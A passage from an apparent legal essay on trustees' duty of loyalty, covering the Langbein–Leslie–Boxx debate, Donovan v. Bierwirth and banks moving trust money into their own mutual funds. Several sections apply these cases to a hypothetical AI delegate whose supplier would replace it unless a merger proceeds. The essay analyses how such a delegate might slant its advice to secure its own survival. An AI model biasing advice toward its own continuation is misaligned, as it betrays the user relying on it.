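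Langbein admitted two important differences between companies and trusts. A company usually has several directors, so some of them can judge a colleague's deal, whereas an American trust normally has only one trustee. Shareholders who distrust the directors can also sell their shares, but a beneficiary usually cannot sell an interest in a trust, and can have the trustee removed only for good cause. Langbein acknowledged that success in company law does not prove that trust law should follow. In England, where trusts more often have several trustees, lawyers have begun to include terms that let trustees without a stake approve a conflict that another trustee has fully disclosed.

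Leslie treated beneficiaries' lack of an exit as a reason for the stricter rule. If a company's managers enrich themselves, its share price may fall and large investors may complain, but a trustee faces no similar pressure. According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, she also favours a complete ban on self-dealing for nonprofit organisations, though she concedes that public opinion is against it. Alice is in a similar position to a beneficiary because she has only one delegate and might be unable to leave after a single-successor merger.

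Langbein did not think the difficulty of watching a trustee justified the strict rule, because beneficiaries find carelessness just as hard to detect, yet the court hears the trustee's defence when they sue for it. He again quoted Smith, who pointed out that a pedestrian is extremely vulnerable to drivers but has only the ordinary law of negligence for protection. One answer, suggested by Leslie's account of company law, is that disloyalty usually pays better than carelessness, and people who cheat take more trouble to hide what they did, while a careless trustee has no particular reason to prepare a false explanation.

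### Asking permission first

Langbein thinks the sole-interest rule has survived because well-advised trustees can avoid it, most easily through the terms of the trust. Even where those terms do not mention a conflict, courts infer permission when the settlor knowingly chose a trustee with a stake, such as a son who will inherit part of the property. According to Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019), Langbein still called the rule "very harsh", but said that an enormous amount of conflicted activity goes on because settlors can alter it.

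Beneficiaries can also give informed consent to a transaction on fair terms. A Victorian judge found it "revolting to one's common understanding" that a person might ask a trustee to do something and then sue the trustee for doing it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, parents can sometimes consent for their children, including unborn children.

Langbein relied most heavily on advance court approval. In *Davoue v. Fanning* (1816), the New York judge who brought the strict English rule into American law said that a trustee could still buy trust property "safely" by asking the court first. The beneficiaries receive notice and can object, and the court can appoint someone to represent minors. The judge then decides whether the purchase is in the beneficiaries' best interest. Langbein reasoned that if judges can decide this before a sale, they can also decide it afterwards.

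When a court inquires before a sale, the beneficiaries can suggest another buyer or a higher price, and the judge can refuse permission with little harm. By the time of a later inquiry, the other buyers may have gone, and much of the evidence about them may come from the trustee. Leslie thought Langbein gave too little weight to advance approval, because it already lets honest trustees carry out good transactions.

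Langbein answered that going to court is public, slow and expensive. A family may not want its affairs discussed in open court, a buyer may not wait for a hearing, and legal fees could exceed the gain on a small transaction. But he expected most trustees to keep asking courts for approval in advance, because a bank with a lot of money to lose would much rather have a judge's order than a chance to defend itself later.

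As a further concession, Langbein suggested that a trustee who could prudently have sought approval in advance should pay the reasonable costs of a beneficiary who sues. On his wording, this would apply even if the trustee won. A beneficiary who loses must normally bear the costs of the challenge, so some would not dare to sue if trustees could defend conflicted transactions on the merits. The concession would make a difference in the merger case, since few people would spend thousands of dollars to challenge a bad insurance arrangement.

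### What the trustee would have to prove

Because the best-interest test is objective, a court would not have to determine what the trustee was thinking. Langbein expected most of the evidence to be plain facts, such as a tax bill the trust had to pay. In a sale of land or a family business, a careful trustee would normally have hired brokers and appraisers, who could testify about the price and the search for buyers.

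Langbein acknowledged that a court or legislature might want a higher standard of proof. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities, before they correct a mistake in a will. Langbein saw no need for that standard here, because the person who made a will is dead and cannot explain it, whereas a trustee is usually alive and can testify. This only partly answers the concern, because the trustee also has a strong interest in giving a favourable account.

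Some scholars think the objective test leaves out part of loyalty. Smith argued in *The Motive, Not the Deed* (2003) that loyalty depends on a fiduciary's reasons for acting. Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib similarly argued in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (2014) that fiduciaries must give the beneficiary's interests a proper place in their deliberations, so good results alone are not enough for compliance.

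A trustee might decide to sell the trust's house because her brother wants it, then hire an appraiser, advertise the house and find that selling is sensible. A prudent trustee would have made the same sale, so she might pass Langbein's test. On the other view, she was disloyal from the start, because she chose the sale for her brother and only later looked for reasons it would benefit the beneficiary. Langbein's requirement that the transaction be prudently "undertaken" partly addresses this problem, since a court could ask what she investigated before deciding, but it would not cover a motive that her actions did not reveal.

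If loyalty is partly a matter of motive, even a court with every document may be unable to tell whether the trustee was loyal, and the trustee may not be sure either. This gives the strict rule a justification that better courtroom procedure does not remove. But the strict rule avoids the question of motive rather than answering it any better, and it applies even to people like Ely, whose motives the judge did not doubt.

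### Professional and amateur trustees

Langbein expected amateur trustees to use his defence most. A bank knows to ask a court before buying trust property, but an aunt looking after her nephew's inheritance may never have heard of the rule. He thought it wrong to leave her at the mercy of "the greediest beneficiary" when her decision had helped the trust.

Leslie came to accept much of this for amateur trustees. *Common Law, Common Sense* (Leslie 2006) proposed separate rules for professionals and amateurs. Leslie would keep the no-further-inquiry rule for professionals, because beneficiaries have trouble spotting deals with a bank's related companies in long, complicated statements. She would let amateurs defend themselves by showing good faith. She argued that their self-dealing is easier to notice and that a rule they do not know about cannot deter them. *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting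 Beneficiaries* (Boxx 2006) summarised and answered the proposal.

Good faith is in one way a more forgiving test than Langbein's. If the aunt honestly believed that she was helping her nephew, but no prudent trustee would have agreed, she would have a defence under Leslie's proposal but not under Langbein's.

Boxx, a law professor at the University of Washington, agreed that amateur and professional trustees differ but doubted that amateurs are easier to watch. Relatives may not speak to each other, and an old family quarrel can lead a trustee to hide things. Even a well-meaning amateur may lack the time or skill to explain what is happening. Professionals, by contrast, send more information than an ordinary beneficiary can understand.

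Boxx also read the cases more cautiously than Leslie, who had cited several decisions as evidence that judges already spare well-meaning amateurs. Boxx found that the judges had mostly relied on established exceptions or other technical grounds, so an amateur whose case fits no exception could still lose. In one case, the trust's terms excused the trustee's loans to himself, and in another the beneficiary had never raised the no-further-inquiry rule.

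Boxx suggested solving some of the problems without changing the rule for professional or amateur trustees. Courts could make it easier for beneficiaries to replace one professional trustee with another, which would create some of the pressure that shareholders exert by selling their shares. When a settlor chose an amateur trustee with a stake, courts could more readily infer that the settlor had accepted the conflict. She thought a general good-faith defence for amateurs went too far, because a beneficiary may need just as much protection from an amateur as from a professional.

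A personal delegate has features of both categories. Its supplier would be a professional business with related companies, while the principal might trust it as people trust a relative.

### American law in 2026

American trust law has not adopted Langbein's defence as its general rule. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have enacted in some form, keeps the strict rule for a trustee's own transactions and softens it for transactions with certain people and companies connected to the trustee. The final text of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2007, also keeps the duty to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest and prohibits self-dealing and other conflicts except in limited circumstances.

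| Transaction | Treatment under the Uniform Trust Code |
|---|---|
| The trustee buys trust property personally | Section 802(b): a beneficiary can undo it unless an exception applies, such as permission in the trust's terms, court approval or valid consent |
| The trustee deals with a spouse, a close relative, an agent or lawyer of the trustee, or a business in which the trustee or a major owner of the trustee has an interest that might affect the trustee's judgment | Section 802(c): a court presumes that a conflict affected the transaction, but the trustee can rebut the presumption |

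Scholars disagree about how far section 802(c) goes. Langbein saw it as the step he wanted the law to take for every conflict. Leslie thought it would free institutional trustees from the no-further-inquiry rule for many deals, because they mostly deal with related companies. Boxx agreed that they mostly do, but denied that the section abolishes the rule for professionals. Under the older law, she explained, a beneficiary had to show that the trustee's own interests were substantially involved before the strict rule applied. If the connection was too remote, the court tested the deal only for prudence. Under the code, the beneficiary no longer has to show this, and the burden is on the trustee. Boxx expected cautious banks to dislike that burden almost as much as a ban.

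Boxx and Leslie also differed over what the trustee must prove. Boxx read the official comment as requiring proof that the deal was in the beneficiaries' best interest, which she considered stricter than fairness. But the test in section 802(c) is whether a conflict affected the transaction. The part of the comment that Leslie quotes lists a fair price and terms similar to those an independent party would have accepted among the factors that help the trustee, and it does not mention best interest. A trustee could therefore argue that selling a house to a related company at a fair price satisfies the section, even if the beneficiary would have done better by keeping it.

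If similar wording governed Alice's delegate, a gain for the delegate itself would fall under the strict rule. A deal with its supplier might fall under the softer rule if a court treated the delegate and the supplier as separate parties.

The code has other exceptions, including one for pooled investment funds run by companies related to the trustee. Delaware had gone further by 2005. Boxx described the state's statute as exempting all transactions with a trustee's affiliates (businesses that control the trustee, are controlled by it or share an owner with it) if the trustee gives notice of the fees. The notice can be in a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to potential buyers. The law of agency has also moved towards Langbein's position through the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* treats this change as weakening the fiduciary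 principle.

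## Donovan v. Bierwirth: pension trustees whose jobs were at stake

ERISA, the 1974 federal statute on American workplace pensions, requires pension trustees to act "solely in the interest" of a plan's members. It also lets a company appoint its own officers as trustees. In 1981 LTV tried to take over Grumman, a maker of military aircraft. Three Grumman officers were trustees of the company's pension plan, which owned Grumman shares, so they had to decide whether to sell those shares to a buyer that might then dismiss the three of them. They refused and spent $44 million of the plan's money on more Grumman shares.

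The Grumman trustees mainly stood to keep their jobs, rather than to profit on shares as Boardman did. This makes their case the closest legal parallel to an AI delegate that a merger would keep running.

### LTV's bid and the trustees' response

LTV made a tender offer for Grumman, offering to buy up to 70% of its shares directly from shareholders at $45 each. The fullest account of what followed is *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (Friendly, 1982), the first appeal decision in the case, which Judge Henry Friendly wrote for a federal appeals court in New York.

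Grumman's board met the day after LTV made the offer. It had a two-page letter in which its investment bank called the price inadequate but gave no supporting figures. Nobody from the bank came to answer questions. The board voted unanimously to oppose the bid. On 28 September John Bierwirth, the chairman, wrote to shareholders that management was "totally committed to defeating this takeover attempt". He warned that LTV's pension fund was short by almost a quarter of a billion dollars and that Grumman people could lose if the two funds merged. He also pointed out that employee plans run by "Grummanites" held about a third of the shares.

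Bierwirth was one of those Grummanites. The other two trustees of the pension plan were Robert Freese, the chief financial officer, and Carl Paladino, the treasurer. They did not meet as trustees until 7 October. According to the trial court's 1981 opinion in *Donovan v. Bierwirth*, the meeting lasted between one and two hours, and the trustees spent about half an hour on whether to tender. John Mullan, a Grumman lawyer, told them they had to decide solely on the basis of the members' best interests. They voted to keep the plan's 525,000 shares, then agreed that it would be prudent to buy more, up to ERISA's limit of 10% of the plan's assets. Before they bought any, Grumman agreed to cover any liability they incurred as trustees, except for wilful misconduct or bad faith.

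| Date | Event | Grumman share price |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 September 1981 | LTV proposes merger talks and Grumman declines | $23.88 to $27.25 |
| 24 September | LTV makes its offer | $45 offered |
| 25 September | Grumman's board opposes the offer | $32.63 to $34.25 |
| 12 October | The plan buys 958,000 shares | $38.61 on average |
| 13 October | The plan buys another 200,000 shares | $36.62 on average |
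| 15 October | First day after a court halts the offer | $28.25 to $29.50 |

The 1,158,000 new shares cost $44,312,380. The court halted LTV's offer because of inadequate disclosure and a threat to competition, and an appeals court upheld that order in November. By then the new shares were worth about $32.5 million.

The US Secretary of Labor sued the trustees on 19 October. About 17,000 of the 22,000 employees in the plan signed petitions approving of what the trustees had done.

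### "With an eye single"

The trustees argued that Congress must have accepted some overlap of interests, since ERISA allows officers to serve as trustees and allows a plan to hold the employer's shares. Friendly agreed, writing that trustees do not breach their duty merely because a step "incidentally benefits the corporation or, indeed, themselves". But they must reasonably conclude, after a "careful and impartial investigation", that the step is best for the members, and they must decide "with an eye single to the interests of the participants and beneficiaries". They must also avoid positions where their work as officers keeps them from being completely loyal as trustees.

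Gilson, in *A Structural Approach to Corporations*, called the conflict between managers and shareholders in a tender offer "obvious and inherent". The trustees argued that Bierwirth had nothing to fear, because LTV had said it would keep him as chief executive of its combined aerospace business. Judge Friendly was not persuaded. LTV had promised nothing to Freese or Paladino, chief executives who receive such promises often leave within a year or so, and running a division of LTV was not the same as running an independent Grumman. He therefore treated the trustees' interest in staying in office as a conflict, without requiring proof that any of them would lose their jobs.

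Bierwirth and Freese had also publicly urged other shareholders not to sell, and those shareholders would have seen a decision to tender the plan's shares as a betrayal. Friendly found it "almost impossible to see" how the two men could have voted to tender, however strong the evidence for doing so. He saw much merit in the Secretary's argument that the trustees should have resigned at once so that neutral trustees could take over until the bid ended. He did not have to decide the point, because the trustees had failed to take much less demanding steps.

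### What the trustees failed to do

The trustees never properly considered whether they should be the ones making the decision. Bierwirth and Freese had already decided some of the same questions for the company, but they treated the trustees' meeting as secondary to the takeover fight.

The trustees also did not consult an independent lawyer. Mullan was a junior employee of Grumman and could hardly have told its chairman to resign as a trustee. Friendly thought the trustees needed legal advice from "someone above the battle", but he added that trustees do not always need outside counsel and that hiring a lawyer would not excuse everything they did.

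The trustees' main reason for opposing LTV was the state of its pension funds, but they knew only what LTV had told investors in a prospectus. They did not look at the reports LTV had to file with the government on each of its 21 pension plans. Those reports would have shown them that about 93% of the pension shortfall was in plans for steelworkers, which LTV kept separate from its other plans, and that the plan for salaried staff at Vought, its aircraft business, had a surplus of about $78 million. The reports would also have given the trustees some support, since the total shortfall was $378 million, not the $225 million they had read about. The trustees also did not find out how far ERISA would have protected Grumman's plan if LTV had tried to merge it with another.

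LTV had said publicly that it did not intend to touch Grumman's plan. The trustees should have asked it to make that promise binding. If LTV had agreed, the members would have had some protection, and if it had refused, the trustees would have had better evidence for their fears.

Friendly considered the purchase of new shares more damaging than the refusal to tender. If LTV's bid succeeded, the plan would own a minority stake in a company controlled by LTV, which the trustees thought would do badly. If the bid failed, the share price would almost certainly fall back to where it had started. Either way, the plan would have done better to wait. The trustees also had little reason to think the purchase was necessary. Bierwirth believed that LTV would probably not get a majority, and Grumman had arranged a bank loan partly so that it could buy its own shares. The trustees did not ask when the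 judge would rule on LTV's offer, and he stopped it the day after they finished buying.

The appeals court accepted that the trustees honestly believed LTV would be bad for the members. But since their judgment "could scarcely be unbiased", they had to take "every feasible precaution" to consider the other side. The court barred them from dealing in Grumman securities without permission, but let them keep managing the plan's other assets, which were more than 90% of the total. It also cancelled the trial judge's appointment of a receiver to manage the shares, because that was a harsh step the circumstances did not require.

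### When the shares went up

On 10 March 1983, with the trial court's permission, the trustees sold the new shares for $47.55 each. The shares had cost $38.34 each, including commissions, and had paid $2.20 each in dividends, so the plan made $11.41 a share, or about $13.2 million. The trial judge then dismissed the Secretary's case, reasoning that the plan had lost nothing because it had sold the shares for more than it paid.

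The Secretary appealed, and the court in *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (Pierce, 1985) had to decide what counts as a loss under ERISA. It heard several proposals.

| Proposed by | How to measure the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees | Sale price against purchase price | No loss |
| The Secretary of Labor | Purchase price against $23, the value the trial judge found the shares would have had without the bid | $15.34 a share, or about $17.8 million |
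| The trial judge, in 1983 | That overpayment, plus what the money would have earned elsewhere, minus the actual profit | About $11.7 million to $22.4 million, depending on the other investments |

Pierce rejected all three. The trustees' measure left out the larger profit the plan might have made on other investments. The Secretary's measure counted a loss of $15.34 a share as soon as the plan bought, although the plan could have sold the shares an hour later for about what it had paid. The court instead compared what the plan had earned on the Grumman shares with what it would have earned if the money had been available for other investments. If several alternatives were equally plausible, the trial judge had to assume the most profitable one, and the trustees had to prove any lower figure.

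The result of that comparison depends on how the trustees would otherwise have invested the money. If they had put all of it into the plan's other stocks, it would have earned $15.43 a share, about $4.7 million more in total than it made on Grumman. But in the trial court's final decision, *Ford v. Bierwirth*, Mishler (1986) found that the plan had been keeping most of its available money in cash and similar investments. He assumed that the plan would have put 16.5% of the money into stocks, left the rest where it was, and earned about $8.7 million. The Grumman purchase had earned $4.5 million more than that, so there was no loss, and he dismissed the case.

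No court finally decided whether the trustees had breached their duty. Pierce thought ample evidence would support finding a breach, including evidence at trial that the trustees expected the share price to fall after they defeated the bid. The price later rose, so the trustees had nothing to repay, but the rise did not rebut that evidence, because their duty depended on what they knew and did in October 1981.

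This leaves a gap in deterrence. A trustee who buys shares to save his job keeps the job if the plan succeeds, and he pays only if the shares do worse than the alternative. Grumman's promise to cover the trustees' liability reduced even that risk. The court in *Boardman* could take away the profit itself. ERISA also makes a fiduciary hand over profits made by using a plan's assets, but it is hard to see how a court could apply that remedy to a job the fiduciary has kept. ERISA lets a court remove a trustee, but removal would not end his employment at the company.

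### Two readings of the test

Langbein counted the 1982 decision as an example of courts replacing sole interest with best interest. That reading has good support. The court did not treat a benefit to the trustees as decisive, and it examined the merits of their decisions in detail, which the no-further-inquiry rule would have made unnecessary. Friendly also refused to apply ERISA's outright ban on acting for someone whose interests are adverse to the plan's, because he read it as covering only transactions between the plan and such a party. In *Metzler v. Graham* (1997), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a ruling for a trustee whose plan had bought land next to two tracts in which he held interests of 33% and 95%.

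On the other reading, the test is strict. A trustee must still look only to the members' interests, and may keep a benefit only if it had no part in the decision. If he cannot put his own interests aside, he should not decide. Other courts have applied the duty in a similar way. In *Leigh v. Engle* (Cudahy, 1984), administrators with close ties to the financier Clyde Engle had put about 30% of a profit-sharing plan's assets into three companies in which Engle's businesses were also investing. The trial court ruled for the defendants, but the appeals court set that ruling aside.

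*Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2025 ruling that went further, against the airline over its employees' retirement plans. The airline's investment manager had used the voting rights on the plans' shares to promote environmental and social goals. The judge found that the airline had acted prudently by industry standards but had disloyally let its own corporate interests influence the plans. According to Paul Hastings' *PHast Track*, the judge relied on the "eye single" wording and faulted the airline for trying "to please BlackRock", a large asset manager. The employees proved no loss and received no damages, but the judge ordered the airline to put at least two independent members on its benefits committee for five years.

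The airline lost even though it had acted prudently, which fits the strict reading. But the judge also thought this kind of investing was financially bad for retirement plans, so the airline might well have lost under Langbein's rule too. The case does not show how the judge would have ruled on a conflicted decision that was clearly good for the members.

Unlike Langbein's rule, the 1982 test as Friendly stated it has no presumption of disloyalty for the trustee to rebut, which makes it easier on trustees. But it is harder on a biased trustee with good evidence, who could pass Langbein's objective test, because it requires the investigation itself to be impartial.

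It is therefore best understood as a best-interest rule with an extra condition, which some trustees cannot meet. For trustees who had publicly promised to defeat the bid, the condition came close to a ban. Congress had also approved the basic conflict by allowing officers to serve as trustees, much as a settlor does by choosing a trustee with a known stake. Without such a statute, a court would have less reason to be as lenient.

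### A delegate that would otherwise be replaced

Alice's supplier will replace her delegate unless the merger goes ahead, which puts the delegate in a similar position to the Grumman officers. There is experimental evidence on whether AI systems favour their own survival, but the 1982 court treated the officers' conflict as serious without proof that they had acted to save their jobs. By analogy, telling Alice that her delegate might survive in some lesser role without the merger would not remove the conflict, just as LTV's promise to Bierwirth did not.

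Under the 1982 test, the delegate could still recommend the merger after an impartial investigation. It would have to check the other delegates' records and debts itself, and get any promises about Alice's data in binding form. If it could not assess the merger impartially, it would have to leave the advice to someone else, preferably before it began arguing for joining. A second agent from the same supplier would be a poor choice, for much the same reason Mullan was.

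Unlike the Grumman trustees, who resisted a combination, Alice's delegate seeks one. The trustees' stake gave them a reason to exaggerate the dangers of joining LTV. The delegate has a reason to play down the dangers of joining the other delegates and to exaggerate the trouble of moving to the newer system. An impartial investigation would therefore have to seriously consider whether the newer system would serve Alice better.

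Recommending a merger is also more like the trustees' purchase of shares than their refusal to tender, because it commits Alice's affairs to something new. The trustees could undo their purchase by selling the shares seventeen months later, but a single-successor merger might leave Alice no comparable way to undo it.

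## Pooled trust funds: trustees who earn more by combining accounts

American banks have combined the property of many small trusts since the early twentieth century. They gain from this because one fund for 500 trusts is less work than 500 separate portfolios, and a bank that also manages the fund may collect a second fee. Courts and legislatures allowed pooling by exempting whole classes of transaction from the sole-interest rule, so a trustee does not have to ask a judge each time. Langbein based his general best-interest rule partly on these exceptions. Pooled funds are the closest parallel in trust law to a merger of delegates, because many people's property goes into one pool and the fiduciary who recommends the pool profits from it.

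### What small trusts gained, and the two rules in the way

A small trust can rarely afford to spread its money widely. Suppose that each mortgage on the market has a 5% chance of failing, and that an investor loses everything on a failed one. A trust with all its money in one mortgage has a 5% chance of losing the lot. If it instead holds a twentieth of its money in each of twenty mortgages, its average loss is still 5%, but its chance of losing a quarter or more falls to about 0.3%. (This assumes that the mortgages fail independently. In a depression many fail together, and the benefit is smaller.)

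Courts began to recognise a duty to diversify trust investments in the late nineteenth century, and the American Law Institute included it in its first Restatement of Trusts in 1935. The trustee of a small trust could hardly diversify without pooling, but two older rules hindered pooling.

Pooling conflicted with the sole-interest rule because the trustee usually sold something to the trusts or earned something from the pool. It also conflicted with the ban on commingling, which requires a trustee to keep each trust's property apart from the trustee's own and from that of other trusts. Suppose a trustee buys two bonds for $1,000 each, one for itself and one for a trust, without recording which is which. If one rises to $1,200 and the other falls to $800, the trustee can claim that the more valuable bond is its own. A trustee who mixes the property of two trusts can favour one of them in the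 same way.

### Mortgages cut into pieces

Banks first pooled trust money through mortgage participations. A bank lent its own money on a mortgage and sold parts of the loan to several of the trusts it managed. Each trust could then own parts of many mortgages.

The bank was selling its own property to trusts it managed, which the sole-interest rule forbids. Under that rule, a beneficiary could have kept the participations that did well and returned any that lost value, even if the bank had done nothing wrong. The bank would in effect have insured every mortgage for free. Langbein argues that banks would have stopped offering participations or charged more for them, and that beneficiaries as a class would have been worse off.

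Most courts refused to apply the rule, some reasoning that the bank made no profit when it sold the pieces without a markup. Langbein doubts this explanation because the bank could still benefit. A good investment record attracts customers and lets a bank charge them more. The bank also bore the mortgage's risk until it had placed all the pieces, which gave it a reason to push them onto its trusts. He thinks the courts allowed the conflict because beneficiaries could expect to be better off with it.

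### Common trust funds

The first common trust fund opened in 1927. It worked like a private mutual fund. A bank put the money of many small trusts into one portfolio, and each trust owned units of it. Congress exempted such funds from fund-level tax in 1936, and the Federal Reserve expressly authorised them by regulation the next year.

Common trust funds needed legislation because they mix the property of different trusts. The Uniform Common Trust Fund Act of 1938 let a trust company set up funds "for the purpose of furnishing investments to itself as fiduciary". By the time Langbein wrote, 34 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the act, and other states had similar laws.

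Banks gained from these funds mostly indirectly. They saved on administration and charged their usual fees as trustees. According to the Federal Reserve's *Conversion of Common Trust Funds to Mutual Funds* (1997), a letter to its bank examiners, banks could not ordinarily charge a common trust fund for investment advice. That limit disappeared when they moved the money into mutual funds.

### The trustee's own mutual funds

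Mutual funds had advantages for beneficiaries. They accept money from any investor, so they can be larger and more varied than a fund restricted to one bank's trusts, and they publish a price every day. A trustee can transfer mutual fund shares directly to a beneficiary or a new trustee, whereas a common trust fund had to cash out a departing trust's units, which could trigger tax. The Federal Reserve added that mutual funds must follow federal rules on disclosure, investments and liquidity that did not apply to common trust funds.

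None of these advantages requires the trustee to run the fund. Langbein notes that Morgan Stanley, as trustee, could invest in Vanguard funds without raising a question of loyalty. The question arises when it chooses its own funds. If a $500,000 trust pays its trustee 1% a year and invests in a mutual fund that charges another 0.75%, the trustee's group earns $5,000 a year from the trust when an outsider runs the fund and $8,750 when the group runs it.

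Nearly every state passed a statute permitting trustees to use affiliated funds, which a company in the trustee's own group runs or services. Section 802(f) of the Uniform Trust Code adopted the same policy in 2000. Under that section, a court does not presume that self-interest influenced a trustee who chose an affiliated fund. If the fund pays the trustee under certain arrangements, the trustee must tell beneficiaries about them at least once a year.

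The trustee must still invest prudently. Under the code's official comment, a trustee choosing a fund must not put its own interests ahead of the beneficiaries'. The total cost must be reasonable, so a trustee whose normal fee covers choosing investments should ordinarily charge less when a fund manager does that work. The trustee must also keep comparing the fund's costs and results with those of competing funds.

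Langbein concludes that best interest has replaced sole interest here. Boxx thought exceptions like section 802(f) might be a larger concern than the code's softer rule for relatives and related companies, because under them courts test some self-dealing only for reasonable care. The two disagree about how much of the duty of loyalty survives, but on either reading the beneficiary has lost the presumption. Section 802(f) is therefore easier on trustees than Langbein's own general rule, which would leave the burden of proof on the bank.

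### The rush to convert, and the lawsuits

In August 1996 Congress let banks convert common trust funds into mutual funds without triggering federal tax on the gains. American Banker's *More Banks Shifting Assets From Trusts to Mutual Funds* (1998) reported that banks transferred $18.1 billion in 1997 and that First Tennessee alone was moving about $750 million into its own funds.

In a February 1997 letter, the Federal Reserve warned that a bank collecting both a trustee's fee and an adviser's fee might appear to have converted its funds mainly for the extra income, and that this would look worse if the fund was new and had no track record. It told examiners to check that banks had reconsidered whether the investment suited each account and had kept documents supporting the decision.

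In American Banker's *OCC Says Trust Conversions May Trip Up Banks*, Lisa Lintecum, an official at the federal agency that supervises national banks, said that ideally a bank would examine each customer relationship separately, but "I'm not sure everyone has done that." By then customers had sued at least three banks, and a court had dismissed one of the cases. Supporters of conversion argued that outside directors and federal regulation justified the added cost. A mutual fund consultant asked whether these safeguards were worth losing 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of return a year.

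First Union made the best-documented payment, $23 million to customers in a 2003 settlement. Between December 1998 and July 1999, the bank converted trust assets into its Evergreen mutual funds. Two customers filed a class action in 2000. According to Financial Planning's *Wachovia Bank Sued for Self-Dealing*, they alleged that the bank had assured customers the conversion would not produce taxable gains. They said that it did, and that the bank told nobody until after the end of 1999, when it was too late to offset the gains against losses.

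The payment is weak evidence about the conflict of interest, since the complaint was largely about tax and the settlement did not resolve the question of loyalty. In return, the customers had to release the bank from a very broad range of claims, and a lawyer for a later plaintiff said the release extended to future violations.

That plaintiff was Ralph Brooks, whose two trusts dated from 1990 and started with $81,700. He had been shot and disabled as a child, and the money was for his medical care and education. In 2006 he sued Wachovia, which had merged with First Union. He alleged that the bank secretly required its staff to put trust money into Evergreen funds and charged him fees at both levels. His lawyer said the fees had recently exceeded the trusts' income. Brooks had reportedly received about $1,300 from the earlier settlement, so the bank could argue that he had already given up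 his claim. A spokesman for Evergreen said the allegations had no merit.

Separately from the trust settlement, First Union paid $26 million in 2001 over its employees' retirement plans. According to American Banker, $10 million was for former members of a plan at Signet, a bank First Union had bought, and $16 million was for members of First Union's own plan. The employees complained that the bank had limited them to its own funds. Insurance covered the whole sum, and the bank admitted no guilt.

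A suit against Bank of America made the conflict more explicit. According to Financial Planning's *Trust Conversions at Core of BoA Suit* (2006), the plaintiffs alleged that the bank bought a series of smaller banks and moved their trust customers into its Nations Funds, which raised costs by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year, or $1,000 to $1,500 on a $500,000 trust. The plaintiffs quoted a 1999 letter in which the bank supposedly told two of them that using outside mutual funds in fiduciary accounts violated "corporate policy". If the letter said this, the bank could not have been comparing its funds with anyone else's. The bank denied wrongdoing.

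Most claims of this kind failed because of a 1998 federal statute unrelated to loyalty. It restricts large class actions that rely on state law and allege deception in the purchase or sale of securities. The statute can reach claims against trustees because trust law is state law and mutual fund shares are securities. In 2008 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of class claims over Bank of America's alleged plan to move trust assets into its own funds. The court had just done the same in a nearly identical case. Orrick's *A Fraud By Any Other Name* explains that a divided panel of another appeals court later applied the statute to a customer's class action, which alleged that LaSalle Bank had kept fees paid by mutual funds without telling him.

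A beneficiary could still sue alone under state law, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $1,500 a year. The exception replaced a simple ban with duties that someone had to enforce, and the 1998 statute then removed the most practical way for beneficiaries to enforce them together.

### Do providers favour their own funds?

Most of the lawsuits ended without findings on their allegations. Better evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the American workplace accounts in which employees choose investments from a menu. The employer draws up the menu with a service provider, often a mutual fund company that can include its own funds alongside those of competitors.

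*It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2015) covers the menus of 2,494 plans at 1,826 companies from 1998 to 2009. It records when a plan added or dropped a fund and whether the fund belonged to the same group as the plan's trustee. It ranks each fund against others of its type by returns over the previous three years.

| Fund's past performance | Yearly chance of removal if unaffiliated | Yearly chance of removal if affiliated |
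|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Best tenth | About 15% | About 15% |

The trustee's own funds therefore had the greatest advantage over outside funds in staying on the menu when they had performed badly. This could be because fund companies' own products differ from the outside funds they select, so Pool and colleagues looked separately at funds that appeared on several menus at once, as the trustee's own fund on at least one and as an outside fund on another. The same fund was still more likely to stay on the menu where its own company was trustee.

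They also estimated a statistical model that allowed for a fund's costs, size, age, volatility and similarity to other funds on the menu. In its simplest version, the odds of removal for an affiliated fund, divided by the odds for an otherwise similar unaffiliated one, are

exp(−0.76 + 0.58 × p),

where p is the fund's performance rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ratio is 0.47 for the worst fund, 0.63 for a middling one and 0.84 for the best. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a plan had a 25% chance of dropping a very poor outside fund, the odds would be one to three. Multiplying them by 0.47 gives a chance of about 13.5% for a similar fund of the trustee's own, which is close to the raw figure in the table.

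Affiliated funds that ranked poorly but stayed on the menu lagged by about 3.96% over the next year, after adjustment for risk and investment style, so knowledge of a coming recovery does not explain why trustees kept them. Employees generally left their money in poorly performing funds. Fund companies had a motive to keep these funds on the menu because other investors were withdrawing money from them.

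The affiliated funds had lower average costs than the outside funds, partly because more of them were simple index funds. Having the provider's funds on the menu may therefore have helped employees in ordinary cases, even though the provider's reluctance to drop its own poorly performing funds hurt employees.

The sample covers only plans that offered shares in the employer's own company, and it ends in 2009. Private trusts might show more favouritism or less. Many have nobody in the employer's position to object to a bad fund, but employers do not always protect plan members well either. Pool and colleagues point out that an employer may get cheaper administration by letting the provider favour its own products.

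### Who must prove what after Cunningham v. Cornell

ERISA, the federal pension statute in the Grumman case, prohibits a fiduciary from causing a plan to enter certain transactions with a "party in interest", a person or business connected to the plan, such as a firm that already provides services to it. The statute then exempts many of these transactions. For example, a plan may make reasonable arrangements for services it needs if it pays no more than reasonable compensation.

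Courts disagreed about who had to address the exemptions at the start of a lawsuit. Cornell University employees sued in 2017, alleging that their two retirement plans had paid far too much for record-keeping by TIAA-CREF and Fidelity. The lower courts dismissed the prohibited-transaction claim because the employees had not adequately alleged that the services were unnecessary or the fees unreasonable.

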